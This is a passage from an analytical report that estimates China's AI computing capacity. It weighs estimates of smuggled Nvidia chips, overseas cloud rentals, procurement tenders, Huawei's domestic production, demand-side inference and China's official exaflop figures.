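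Multiplying the low ends of the ranges gives about 8,000 chips a year, and multiplying the high ends gives 1.8 million. Using the geometric middle of each range, which is as many times larger than the low end as it is smaller than the high end, gives about 75 vendors selling 1,560 chips each, or 117,000 chips a year. Epoch AI assumes that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through such vendors, which raises the total to 143,000 a year.

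Almost all of that total depends on an assumption about large sellers. Press reports put the average at about 200 chips a year per vendor, and at that rate 70 vendors would sell only 14,000. The range extends much higher because reporters also found single orders of 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips. These orders may be unusual, since large orders attract reporters, but the biggest sellers also have good reason to avoid the press. A chip that one dealer sold to another could also be counted twice.

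Epoch AI modeled each vendor's sales as varying partly with the whole market and partly independently. If every vendor sold the same randomly drawn amount, the interval would be far too wide, because one extreme draw would apply to the whole market. Fully independent draws would make it too narrow, because high and low amounts would mostly cancel out.

Sales seem to have grown in 2025, after the United States began requiring licences for the H20. The *Financial Times* found that dealers sold about $1 billion of Nvidia chips in three months. PC Gamer's *Financial Times report suggests chip smugglers shifted an alleged $1 billion* puts the price of a rack at about $489,000. If each rack held eight B200s, $1 billion would buy about 16,000 chips, or 41,000 H100e. Epoch AI assumes a cheaper mix of chips, so it estimates a larger number, 24,000, but almost the same compute, 44,000 H100e.

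One seller, Gate of the Era, reportedly accounted for almost $400 million. At the same price, that is about 6,500 chips, or an annual rate of 26,000, more than twice the top of the usual range per vendor. Epoch AI therefore allowed for sellers with annual rates of up to 40,000 chips during those months.

Grunewald and Fist also checked how many chips sellers claimed to have in stock. They found 57 listings for servers and 75 for individual cards on three Chinese websites. Where sellers gave quantities, these averaged about 1,200 GPUs for server listings and 400 for cards. Applying the averages to every listing gives:

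57 × 1,200 + 75 × 400 ≈ 98,000 chips

The result is of the same order of magnitude as their annual estimate, but it measures stock on offer in December 2024, not sales over a year. Some listings were probably fake, and two dealers could have advertised the same servers. Prices may be better evidence that the trade was large. Grunewald and Fist report that smuggled chips cost little more than chips bought legally in the United States and arrived within weeks, which would be surprising if only a few thousand a year were reaching Chinese buyers.

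### Why the blend is higher and narrower

| Method | Median (H100e) | 90% interval (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Diversion cases | 530,000 | 180,000–1.6 million |
| Sales by vendors | 700,000 | 230,000–2.3 million |
| Blend | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |

Epoch AI gives more weight to the diversion cases because indictments contain specific quantities. The combined estimate is still closer to the vendor estimate because Epoch AI averages random draws from the two methods. Both methods occasionally produce very high totals, which pull up many of the averages. For example, if each method were equally likely to give 200,000, 500,000 or 1.4 million, each would have a median of 500,000, but the median of the averages would be 800,000.

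Averaging also narrows the interval, because a very low draw from one method rarely coincides with a very low draw from the other, so the blend's lower end of 290,000 is above the lower ends of both methods. This narrowing is justified if the two methods' errors are independent. They aren't entirely, because five of the twelve diversion cases, all small, also appear in the evidence on sales. Epoch AI calls it "almost certain" that the true total exceeds 300,000. That seems too strong, given that its estimate from the diversion cases alone has a lower end of 180,000.

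The two medians are fairly close, but this provides little support for the 25% detection rate. The midpoint calculation would need a rate of 22% to match the vendor median of 700,000 exactly, and 67% or 7% to match the ends of the vendor interval. The resale market evidence therefore makes a rate of 80% look unlikely but hardly narrows the rest of the range.

### The CNAS and ChinaTalk estimates

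Grunewald and Fist estimated only the 2024 total, with a median of about 140,000 chips. ChinaTalk used that median for 2024 and ran its own simulation for 2025.

| Estimate | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 | 140,000 (from CNAS) | 169,000 |
| Chips, 2025 | none | 216,000 | 280,000 |
| H100e, 2024 | 103,000 | 140,000 | 159,000 |
| H100e, 2025 | none | 312,000 | 480,000 |
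| **H100e, both years** | | **452,000** | **663,000** |

Epoch AI's estimates for the two years don't add up exactly to its total because the median of a sum generally differs from the sum of the medians. ChinaTalk's 2024 estimate in H100e is higher than CNAS's because ChinaTalk assumed that nearly all the smuggled chips were H100s or H200s, while CNAS's mix included many A100s. For 2025, a little over half of the difference between ChinaTalk's and Epoch AI's estimates comes from the number of chips, and the rest comes from Epoch AI's assumption that about half of the chips were Blackwells.

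All three medians lie well within the others' intervals where they can be compared, but that agreement is weak evidence because the estimates are not independent. ChinaTalk takes its 2024 figure from CNAS, Epoch AI's vendor model uses CNAS's ranges, and all three estimates draw on a small set of newspaper investigations. Epoch AI also received feedback from both CNAS authors and ChinaTalk's analyst.

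A mistake in CNAS's assumptions could therefore affect all three estimates. Grunewald and Fist admit that they probably underestimated the difficulty of smuggling, because they concentrated on how it could succeed. In October 2023, they had estimated a 50% chance that smugglers would move more than 12,500 chips in 2024, and their later median was eleven times that number.

Epoch AI's list of diversion cases is more independent of CNAS, because prosecutors brought the Supermicro charges nine months after CNAS published its estimate. The list also suggests CNAS gave too little weight to large buyers. Besides small dealers, CNAS modelled one to ten cloud companies in South and Southeast Asia, each ordering 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and diverting 40 to 99% of them. CNAS gave smuggling through such companies only about a 20% chance of being a major route in 2024. If the allegations are broadly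 right, the Supermicro scheme alone operated on that scale, though much of its volume came in 2025.

However, ChinaTalk's and Epoch AI's estimates both draw on the Supermicro case. ChinaTalk raised its median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e after the charges became public. An acquittal, or proof that fewer servers reached China, would lower both estimates. The Malaysia trade gap is better independent evidence because it doesn't rely on dealers or indictments, but it may include legal shipments.

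## Rented computing and procurement notices

A Chinese company can train a model without importing chips by renting servers in another country, sending its data there and downloading the finished model. The location of those chips doesn't reveal who uses them, because the user's name is usually in a private contract. ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud companies what share of their compute serves companies based in China, and none would answer.

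### Owning and renting under American law

Until November 2026, American law treated owning a chip abroad and renting one differently. According to BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), exporting advanced chips to a company with headquarters in China has required a licence since November 2023, even if the office receiving them is in another country. Renting didn't count as an export, a position BIS took on cloud computing in 2009 and reaffirmed in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). If the chips used by Beihe, the invented developer, were advanced enough to be controlled, its supplier would have needed a licence for the 20,000 that Beihe owns in Malaysia, but the Singaporean cloud company could have rented Beihe another 50,000 without one.

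The BIS rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 removes much of this difference for large rentals. Its threshold of about 760 H100s equals only about 300 Blackwell chips, or roughly four of Nvidia's racks. Morrison Foerster notes that the threshold also applies to the combined capacity of "linked data centers", which share work over a network as if they were one site.

The rule exempts recommendation systems for online shops and social media, according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The exemption makes it harder to judge what a rental is for, even when an analyst has identified the user. ByteDance, for example, could use the same Malaysian data center to choose videos for TikTok users or to train a language model.

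Under the rule, overseas data centers that serve Chinese companies must now identify their end users (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*). The rule also requires "robust due diligence" on who owns or controls those customers (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). These records could in time contain the evidence that estimators lack, but the companies and American officials will hold them, and outsiders probably won't see them.

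Both main public estimates of remote access predate the rule and could soon be too high if data centers drop their Chinese customers. Chinese companies could also spread their rentals over many small, unlinked sites, which would be harder to find.

### ChinaTalk's simulation

ChinaTalk estimated that Chinese companies could use about 1.03 million H100e abroad, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. That is more than its estimate for any other source of Chinese compute. The 1.03 million figure includes clusters that Chinese companies built abroad as well as ordinary rentals, so it would count both Beihe's own servers in Malaysia and the ones it rents there.

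The estimate is a Monte Carlo simulation with roughly this structure:

remote compute = (known clusters in Southeast Asia + use of American, European and other Asian data centers) × multiplier for undiscovered access

ChinaTalk's estimate uses a range for each input, including Tencent's and Alibaba's projects in Southeast Asia. The largest source of uncertainty is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that Oracle runs for ByteDance. The range for INF Tech, a Chinese AI company, is narrower because its number of chips is confirmed. For data centers in other regions, ChinaTalk relied on tender documents and other reports.

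The multiplier accounts for unreported deals. Suppose, as an invented example, that the known arrangements came to 700,000 H100e. A multiplier of 1.1 would give 770,000, and a multiplier of 2 would give 1.4 million. Errors in separate clusters partly cancel, but an error in the multiplier shifts the whole total in one direction, and researchers have little evidence for choosing its value. ChinaTalk's author had heard many stories of Chinese customers persistently asking for access from neoclouds, the smaller companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, but didn't know how many neoclouds had agreed.

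ChinaTalk's range for remote access looks too narrow. ChinaTalk calls remote access "the mother of all uncertainties", yet the top of its range is only three times the bottom, compared with about seven times for smuggled chips. If remote access is harder to estimate, its range should be wider than the one for smuggled chips.

ChinaTalk also doubts that Chinese companies can use these chips for large training runs, because of latency, the delay in sending data over long distances. That seems a weak objection when the chips are all in one place, because during training they exchange results mainly with each other, and the connection to China carries little more than instructions and the finished model. Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have been training their latest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centers. Latency would matter much more if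 a company combined small rentals in several countries into one run.

### The 9 million chips for rent

The other main estimate starts from the world's supply of chips. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, took Epoch AI's sales figures and removed the chips that Chinese customers probably couldn't rent:

| Step | H100e left |
|---|---|
| American-designed AI chips sold from 2022 to the end of 2025 | 20 million |
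| After removing sales to China and to companies that don't offer cloud services | 16 million |
| After removing what American frontier developers use at cloud companies | 11 million |
| After sorting through Nvidia's smaller customers | 9 million |

For the third step, King included developers' data centers that opened as late as May 2026, because chips need three to six months of testing and preparation after a sale.

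The 9 million is an upper bound on what Chinese companies could rent, since reaching it would mean renting every available chip in the world. Some of those chips probably aren't for rent. Epoch AI describes the large cloud companies as renting out only part of their compute, and they need the rest for their own products.

King's lower bound is 670,000 H100e, the amount that Chinese companies rent according to news reports. The upper bound is 13 times higher because it measures what cloud companies could supply rather than what reporters have found. King thinks the true figure is probably near the lower bound if the reports are accurate. It could be even lower, since a report may describe planned capacity as if it were already running.

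ChinaTalk's median is about 1.5 times King's lower bound. A multiplier of 1.5 for undiscovered deals would explain the whole difference, so the two estimates may largely agree on the known cases. Both depend heavily on the same kind of reporting, so any agreement between them isn't independent confirmation.

The percentage by which rentals raise China's total depends on the estimate of its starting stock. King calculates that modest rentals of 670,000 H100e could raise China's compute by more than 60%, which implies a starting stock of about 1.1 million. Adding the same rentals to ChinaTalk's own estimate of about 1.8 million H100e inside China would raise the total by only 37%.

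In ChinaTalk's other article, Nick Corvino estimates that Chinese models need about 2.8 million H100e of compute and points out that demand could help researchers infer how much Chinese companies rent. Subtracting the 1.8 million H100e inside China leaves 1 million to check the rentals against. But this remainder is very sensitive to errors in the two larger numbers. If demand were 2.5 million and the stock inside China 2.1 million, both well within the uncertainty, the remainder would be only 400,000.

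### The best-documented rentals

News reports and company deals give chip counts for only a few arrangements:

| Chinese user | Location | Reported size | Approximate H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | Japanese cloud company | 15,000 B200s | 38,000 |
| INF Tech | Jakarta, Indonesia | 2,300 Blackwells | 6,000 |
| Employer of the engineers with hard drives | Malaysia | 300 servers | 2,400, if each has eight H100s |

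Together these come to about 46,000 H100e, less than 5% of ChinaTalk's median. Most of the estimate therefore depends on clusters whose size nobody has confirmed.

ByteDance's capacity in Malaysia is the most important of these. SemiAnalysis describes ByteDance as Oracle's largest customer, and ChinaTalk also cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that ByteDance is working with Nvidia through a company called Aolani Cloud. These reports are good evidence of the relationships but much weaker evidence of how many chips are running. By one projection, the largest cluster shared by Oracle and ByteDance could eventually reach the equivalent of 250,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips, or more than 600,000 H100e. At Colossus 2's ratio of compute to power, a cluster that size would need around 530 megawatts of IT power. Satellite images could show whether someone had built a site that large, but not whether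 ByteDance was the only tenant.

The Tencent deal comes with both a price and a chip count. Carnegie Endowment puts it at $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s, or $80,000 per chip. Without the chip count, an analyst would have to work it out from the price:

number of chips = contract value ÷ (hourly rent per chip × hours in the contract)

At an assumed $3 per chip per hour, $1.2 billion would rent about 15,200 chips for three years but only 9,100 for five. The length of a contract is often secret, so contract values alone give very rough counts. The Carnegie Endowment mentions contracts of five to seven years in Southeast Asia. Much of the capacity in them is reserved for future use, so counting it all at signing would overstate what Chinese companies can use today.

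The *Wall Street Journal* reported in November 2025 that INF Tech, a Shanghai company, had gained access to about 2,300 Blackwell chips in a Jakarta data center. The chips filled 32 racks, and at 72 chips per rack that makes 2,304, so the figures are consistent. A rack count is easier to check than a projected cluster size because someone who has been inside the building can confirm it.

According to the *Wall Street Journal*, the engineers who flew to Malaysia with hard drives in March 2025 worked for a Chinese company that had rented about 300 servers there. The account shows that a Chinese company could carry its training data abroad by hand to avoid a slow or conspicuous transfer over the internet, but it doesn't show how common this is.

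Megaspeed also rents chips to Chinese companies, so an analyst could count some of its chips twice, as both rented and smuggled.

### What a Chinese tender says

Private companies such as ByteDance can keep their contracts secret, but Chinese government bodies, universities and state-owned companies publish many of their purchases. A tender notice invites suppliers to bid and describes what the buyer wants. An award notice names the winner and usually the price. In a typical example from Exovera's *China's Procurement of Restricted NVIDIA AI Chips*, the Guangdong Institute of Intelligent Science and Technology acquired ten Nvidia H100s on April 9, 2024, through a contract it had awarded to Shenzhen Junzheng Technology. Few other public records give the buyer, seller, date, chip model and quantity together.

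A tender shows only that a buyer wanted the chips. An award is better evidence, but the supplier may still fail to deliver, especially with restricted chips, which can be hard to find. Costello (2026), of the business data firm WireScreen, analysed more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records and traced a network of 374 companies. Military units had tried to get Nvidia hardware in about 500 instances, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military has been acquiring Nvidia chips even post Washington export controls*. That count doesn't show how many of the attempts led to deliveries, and an analyst would also have to check whether a unit had advertised the same purchase twice. WireScreen's separate work on Tsinghua University provides stronger evidence because it found contracts that the university had awarded for A100s and H100s between November 2025 and May 2026.

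Tenders can also reveal much larger purchases of Chinese chips. China Mobile, a state-owned telecom operator, published two calls for a total of more than 9,200 servers with Huawei's Ascend chips. ChinaTalk's *China’s Weird Chip Surplus, Explained*, which draws on Chinese press articles from November 2024, notes that such a server usually has four to eight chips:

9,200 × 4 = 36,800 chips

9,200 × 8 = 73,600 chips

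If they were all Ascend 910Bs, at 0.32 H100e each, the purchase would total between 12,000 and 24,000 H100e. Knowing the server's exact model would remove most of this uncertainty, so an analyst should look for it in the technical annexes or award notices before reporting a range.

The Chinese magazine *Caijing* estimated that China added 300,000 Huawei chips in 2024. China Mobile's two tenders would represent 12–25% of them, a large share even at the low end. The tenders can therefore help test an estimate of Huawei's sales, but adding them to that estimate would count China Mobile's chips twice.

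A purchase also does not show that anyone uses the chips. The same ChinaTalk article cites an estimate that Chinese AI computing centers used only about a third of their available chip-hours in the first half of 2024. Idle capacity was worst at centers belonging to telecom operators and local governments, which are also the buyers most likely to publish tenders. Some buyers have since added conditions that make their notices more informative. A project in Dezhou, Shandong province, required the contractor to run the center for at least five years and earn a minimum annual revenue from its computing.

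### The C4ADS study

In a study published on September 9, C4ADS (2026) used Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and corporate records to trace how restricted Nvidia chips reach China, both through direct purchases by universities and research institutions and through shipments via neighbouring countries. It also examined who owns Megaspeed and found that some of the company's ultimate owners may have ties to China.

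C4ADS searched procurement contracts dated between July 1, 2025 and January 15, 2026. It found at least 56 restricted chips worth 11.9 million yuan, or $1.7 million. The buyers were in Beijing, Shanghai, Xiamen, Kunming, Changchun and Nanjing, and most had ties to the Chinese government and defence industry.

C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026), a July fact sheet, gives examples of procurement documents. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state institute, awarded a contract for four A100s to a supplier that wasn't an authorised Nvidia distributor. Peking University's health science center bought a single "lot" that combined an Nvidia network switch, Dell storage and a Huawei server. Buyers often put restricted chips in large mixed orders like this, where they are harder to notice.

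C4ADS's count of 56 chips "procured" by institutions may include 12 for which Shanghai Maritime University had not yet awarded a contract. The university wanted two A800s and ten RTX 4090 gaming cards to control a container terminal remotely. If the count includes them, institutions had contracted to buy no more than 44 chips.

For the second route, C4ADS found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million in total. They went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China. The average shipment was worth $268,000, about the price of one server with eight chips. At $31,000 per chip, including its share of the server, the 50 shipments would contain around 430 chips. Some of these could have ended up at the universities, so adding the 430 to the 56 might double-count them.

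C4ADS rightly warns that these findings understate diversion. It counted only chips named in the documents, so it would have missed a contract for "one AI server", as well as everything that private companies bought without a public tender.

### What 56 chips can prove

These small purchases show that restricted chips were for sale in China and that public institutions were willing to buy them openly. The notices also name suppliers that investigators can trace. The chips were not necessarily all smuggled. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese customers legally bought nearly 198,000 A100s before the October 2022 controls, and the A800 was legal for another year. A university that bought an A100 in 2025 could have received an old one from a Chinese reseller. The ten H100s in Guangdong are stronger evidence of diversion, because Nvidia sold the slower H800 to China in place of the H100.

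C4ADS's count of 56 university chips is close to useless for measuring the scale of smuggling. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers moved 280,000 chips into China in 2025, or about 150,000 in six and a half months, which is roughly 2,700 times C4ADS's count. The difference doesn't count much against Epoch AI's estimate, because the largest buyers of smuggled chips are probably companies that don't publish tenders. The count doesn't support the estimate either, because nobody knows what fraction of restricted chips appears by name in public contracts.

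C4ADS's fact sheet overstates its evidence in calling universities and research institutions "a key channel" for restricted hardware. These buyers may matter because of who they are, since a few chips can be enough for a military laboratory's work. But the 56 chips provide at most about 56 H100e of computing power if none was faster than an H100. INF Tech's rental in Jakarta alone provides about a hundred times as much.

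Repeating the same search every six months could be more informative than a single count. Finding fewer H100s and more Ascends would suggest that public institutions were switching to Chinese chips, but only if buyers kept publishing the same details. C4ADS (2024) reviewed more than 100,000 procurement documents for a *New York Times* investigation and identified 12 state-affiliated buyers of restricted chips. Such publicity gives buyers a reason to disclose less. Official data already conceal some purchasers' names, which The Wire China's *Nvidia's China Partners and the PLA* takes as a general sign of a sensitive, state-controlled organisation. Fewer notices could therefore mean that institutions were buying fewer restricted chips, or only that they had stopped naming the chips.

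## Adding the evidence into a national total

Before adding these estimates together, an analyst has to choose which of the four quantities to total. ChinaTalk chose usable compute, which includes chips rented abroad:

usable compute = legal imports + smuggled chips + domestic chips + remote access − overlaps − retired chips

The first three terms roughly give the chips located in China. In April 2026, ChinaTalk estimated the first four terms and deducted nothing for the last two. Most of its inputs run to the end of 2025.

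### The supply-side sum

| Source of compute | Central estimate (H100e) | 90% interval (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Domestic chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Remote access | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| **Total** | **2.8 million** | **1.8–4.8 million** |

H20s make up nearly half of the legal imports and H800s another quarter. The A100 figure, 62,000 H100e, is the least certain because Nvidia sold the same chip worldwide, so China's share is an estimate. AMD's chips add only about 22,000 H100e.

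I would keep ChinaTalk's interval for the total, even though it looks too wide for its inputs, because the interval for remote access is probably too narrow. ChinaTalk seems to have added up the four low ends (1.75 million) and the four high ends (4.8 million), which would be right only if all four estimates erred in the same direction. If the errors were independent, they would partly cancel, and combining them in the usual way (taking the square root of the sum of their squares) would give about 2.2 to 4.0 million.

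The total depends much more on whether it includes rented chips than on which smuggling estimate it uses:

| Version of the sum | Inside China (H100e) | Usable (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk's figures | 1.82 million | 2.84 million |
| With Epoch AI's 660,000 smuggled | 2.03 million | 3.05 million |
| With King's lower bound of 670,000 for rentals | 1.82 million | 2.49 million |

Leaving out remote access lowers ChinaTalk's total by 36%. Using Epoch AI's median for smuggling raises it by 7%.

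### What Chinese chipmakers add

ChinaTalk counts about 2.4 million domestic AI chips:

| Maker | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei, Ascend 910C | 650,000 | 499,000 |
| Huawei, Ascend 910B | 600,000 | 201,800 |
| Alibaba (T-Head) | 470,000 | 70,500 |
| Cambricon | 170,000 | 44,000 |
| Hygon | 160,000 | 26,600 |
| Baidu (Kunlunxin) | 200,000 | 25,800 |
| Enflame, Iluvatar, MetaX, Moore Threads and Biren | 195,000 | 36,700 |

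ChinaTalk considers these figures more reliable than its smuggling and remote access estimates because company reports contain the numbers. Some smaller makers do report them, but Huawei, Alibaba and Baidu, which account for 88% of the compute, don't disclose in their accounts how many AI chips they made. The count for several of the smallest makers also stops around June 2025, so it leaves out half a year of sales.

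Huawei's output matters most, and estimates of it for 2025 range from 200,000 to about 800,000 Ascend chips. Using Bernstein's figures would lower ChinaTalk's domestic total to roughly 760,000 H100e, and using the Commerce Department's would lower it to about 530,000, slightly below the bottom of ChinaTalk's interval.

One way to check Huawei's output is to ask how many chips its suppliers could support. The scarcest part is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory placed beside the processor to feed it data quickly. Chinese firms stockpiled about 13 million foreign stacks, of 16 gigabytes each, before American controls on HBM took effect. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80% of them and that one chip in five failed during packaging, when the processor and memory are joined. A 910B takes four stacks and a 910C takes eight:

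stacks available to Huawei = 13 million × 80% = 10.4 million

stacks used by the end of 2025 = (300,000 910Bs × 4 + 610,000 910Cs × 8) ÷ 80% = 7.6 million

further 910Cs possible = 2.8 million × 80% ÷ 8 = 280,000

This limit can't show which estimate for 2025 is right, because the whole stockpile could have supported more than a million 910Cs, well above every estimate. But a lower estimate for 2025 means Huawei had more stacks left for 2026. With Bernstein's figures for 2025, Huawei would have used only 5.25 million stacks and could make about 515,000 more 910Cs from the rest. That number depends heavily on Huawei's assumed share of the stockpile, and falls to 150,000 if the share is 70%.

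For 2026, Epoch AI estimates 1.5 million Ascend chips, equivalent to 880,000 H100e:

| Chip | Memory | Chips | Approximate H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, not HBM | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign stockpile and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 330,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |

An analyst who had treated the HBM supply as a firm limit on production would have missed half of these chips. Huawei got around the shortage by designing the 950PR to work with slower memory that China can make in quantity. The 950PR is less useful for tasks that depend on moving data quickly, but H100e doesn't measure memory speed, so a 950PR counts for as much as a 950DT.

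The estimate matches a *Wall Street Journal* report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million units. But Epoch AI's figure for the 950PR comes from a press report of Huawei's plans, so both figures partly reflect what the company hoped to do. The quantity of smuggled memory is even less certain, because Epoch AI inferred it from unusual increases in two distributors' revenue and calls the result "highly speculative".

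The stockpile of foreign HBM should run out in 2026. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce about 1 million H100e a year by 2028 using only Chinese HBM. ChinaTalk estimates that 1.82 million H100e were inside China. Huawei's 2026 output alone would increase that stock by almost half, so ChinaTalk's total is already out of date.

### Chips made, sold and installed

Huawei may make a chip in one quarter and sell it in the next, and the buyer may start using it in a third. A national total can therefore depend on whether an analyst counts chips when they are made, sold or put into use. Epoch AI's ownership data mostly use the date when a chipmaker records revenue, which can be when it delivers the chips to a server assembler. The assembler still has to build the servers, and the data center may need weeks or months to install them. Sales data also leave out chips the maker hasn't sold.

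Cottier and Bye assumed that Huawei's chips enter use four months after they are sold. At Epoch AI's estimated rate for 2026, Huawei produces about 290,000 H100e in that time. A production estimate would include those chips, but a satellite survey of operating buildings would not. A gap of that size between the two would therefore be normal and wouldn't suggest that anyone was hiding chips.

Chips counted as domestic can contain imported parts. A teardown of the Ascend 910C found silicon from TSMC and memory from South Korean makers. An analyst who counted those parts as imported compute and then added the finished Ascend chips would count the same processors twice.

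### Working backwards from demand

In a companion article for ChinaTalk, Nick Corvino tried to infer China's stock of chips from the work they do. He began with inference and estimated how many H100e would have to run continuously to handle it:

| Inference workload | H100e running continuously |
|---|---|
| AI services that businesses connect to their own software | 50,000 |
| Surveillance, military-related and industrial systems | 45,000 |
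| Recommendations on shopping and video apps | 30,000 |
| Casual users, perhaps 300 million people | 1,000 |
| Everything else, including regular chatbot users and video generation | 111,000 |
| **Total** | **237,000** |

The estimate for businesses starts from American data. OpenAI disclosed that about 200 organisations each used more than a trillion tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) and about 9,000 used more than 10 billion. Corvino treats these as annual minimums and assumes that one H100e handles 0.8 million tokens an hour, which gives at least 41,000 H100e. He then adds other American companies' services and assumes that China needs about 40% of the American total. His estimate of 50,000 H100e for China implies an American total of 125,000, two thirds of which is not based on usage data. The surveillance figure is weaker still, because nobody outside China knows how much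 of the video from its 600–700 million cameras goes through AI chips in data centers.

Chips that serve users aren't busy all the time, because demand falls at night and operators keep some chips spare for sudden peaks. Corvino assumes these chips are busy 55% of the time, so 237,000 running H100e require 431,000 installed.

He estimates training separately, starting from the 2.788 million chip-hours that DeepSeek disclosed for its V3 model. He raises this by half because he suspects Chinese developers understate their use, then adds up the computing that large companies, smaller developers and state bodies likely use for training and research. The total is 298 million H100e-hours a year, about 71 times the adjusted V3 figure. If training chips work for four months a year at 80% utilization, each provides 2,336 hours, so China would need 128,000 H100e for training.

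Together, inference and training need about 558,000 H100e. Corvino then assumes that only 20% of all the chips China has bought are working at any moment, since many are in transit, awaiting installation or in reserve:

558,000 ÷ 20% = 2.8 million H100e

### Why the match proves little

The supply and demand estimates agree almost exactly, and were reportedly compared only after both were finished. But the demand estimate depends heavily on the assumed utilization rate. A rate of 15% would have given 3.7 million, and 25% would have given 2.2 million. ChinaTalk's range of 10–30% gives between 1.9 and 5.6 million. Because both estimates have such wide ranges, their agreement to within a few percent is mostly luck.

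The last division also seems to count idle chips twice. The 558,000 already includes inference chips waiting for requests and training chips waiting for their next run. Corvino defines the 20%, however, as the share of all chips doing anything at a given moment. It should therefore apply only to the chips actually working. Those are the 237,000 for inference and, spreading the training hours over the whole year, another 34,000 for training:

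(237,000 + 34,000) ÷ 20% ≈ 1.4 million H100e

That is half the published estimate, so it no longer matches the supply total. A stock of 2.8 million chips would be working less than 10% of the time, which is just outside Corvino's range. He could keep his result by redefining the 20% as the share of chips that companies have put into service. But then four fifths of China's chips would not be in service, which is hard to believe when Chinese companies are smuggling chips and renting more abroad.

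The two totals also differ in scope, because Corvino describes his result as the stock of chips China has bought, whereas the supply total includes a million H100e that Chinese companies mostly rent. The 1.82 million H100e inside China is a closer comparison. The corrected calculation implies that this stock works about 15% of the time, which is within his range.

The demand estimate is still useful as a rough check on extreme claims, though it can't distinguish between 1.5 million and 3 million H100e. Anyone who argued that China had 20 million would have to explain why nearly all of them were idle, or find some enormous use that Corvino missed.

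### China's official figures

China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) publishes a national total for "intelligent computing power", the official term for AI compute. It gives the figure in exaflops (EFLOPS), or 10¹⁸ operations per second. Xinhua's *China home to over 6,000 AI firms in 2025* (2026) reported 1,590 EFLOPS for the end of 2025.

The conversion depends on the length of the numbers in those operations. An H100 performs about 989 × 10¹² dense operations per second with 16-bit numbers:

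1,590 × 10¹⁸ ÷ (989 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.6 million H100e

The official figure almost certainly refers to 16-bit numbers. Gao (2026), in *报告指出:我国智能算力规模位居全球第二*, summarises a report from China's National Data Administration that gives the same total and labels it FP16, the standard 16-bit format. If the figure used 8-bit numbers, the result would be about 800,000 H100e. With 32-bit numbers and the H100's general arithmetic units, it would be nearly 24 million, more than the estimated world stock. If operators reported chip speeds with sparsity, the true total could be as little as half the 16-bit estimate.

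Older figures used a different basis. The Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025) cites MIIT's total of 90 EFLOPS of AI compute at the end of 2024, while Tao (2025), in *China's AI compute centers*, gives 788 EFLOPS for June 2025. Most of this apparent ninefold increase in six months must come from the change from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers. The 90 EFLOPS was part of an overall total of 280 EFLOPS, which clearly continues the 32-bit series that stood at 268 EFLOPS a few months earlier.

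China's apparent fifteenfold overshoot of its 2025 target has the same cause. MIIT's *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure* (2023) aimed for 300 EFLOPS by 2025, with 35%, or 105 EFLOPS, for AI. Those figures are almost certainly in 32-bit terms.

On the new basis, the series looks like this:

| Date | Official total (EFLOPS) | At the H100's 16-bit speed |
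|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 788 | 0.80 million H100e |
| September 2025 | about 1,054 | 1.07 million H100e |
| December 2025 | 1,590 | 1.61 million H100e |
| March 2026 | 1,882 | 1.90 million H100e |
| June 2026 | 2,185 | 2.21 million H100e |
| September 2026 | 2,592 | 2.62 million H100e |

The March figure comes from Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China’s Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026) and the June 2026 figure from Xinhua (2026). *我国智能算力规模达2592EFLOPS* (Zhou and Zhao, 2026) reports the latest total and its 146% growth in a year, which together imply the September 2025 figure.

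At the end of 2025, the official total was 12% below ChinaTalk's estimate for chips inside China and 21% below the version that includes Epoch AI's smuggling figure. That is fairly close for such different methods. This agreement is better evidence than the match between supply and demand, because MIIT presumably didn't rely on American researchers for its number.

The comparison looks much worse six months earlier, in June 2025, when the official total was about 800,000 H100e. ChinaTalk's estimates of legal imports and of chips smuggled in during 2024 add up to 600,000. That would leave only 200,000 for all domestic chips and everything smuggled in early 2025, and Huawei's older 910Bs alone could account for most of that.

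The official total then rose by about 540,000 H100e in the last quarter of 2025, as much as You and colleagues think Huawei made in the whole year. Data centers may have switched on a backlog of chips, but it seems at least as likely that MIIT began counting sites it had previously missed. Growth in 2026 is easier to explain. The total rose by about 1 million H100e in nine months, and Huawei would supply around 660,000 of that under Epoch AI's forecast. Other Chinese makers and imports could plausibly supply the rest.

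MIIT's five-year plan, *信息通信行业发展“十五五”规划* (2026), sets a target of 9,800 EFLOPS for 2030 but doesn't specify the number format or define what counts toward the total. The Beijing Municipal Government's glossary, *名词解释*, describes AI computing centers as clusters of servers built on GPUs, FPGAs (chips whose circuits the user can reconfigure) and similar processors. If MIIT uses the same definition, its total includes gaming cards and older chips that the supply-side sum leaves out. It may also miss smuggled chips, since their owners have little reason to report them. These errors would partly cancel, so the two totals could agree while covering different hardware.

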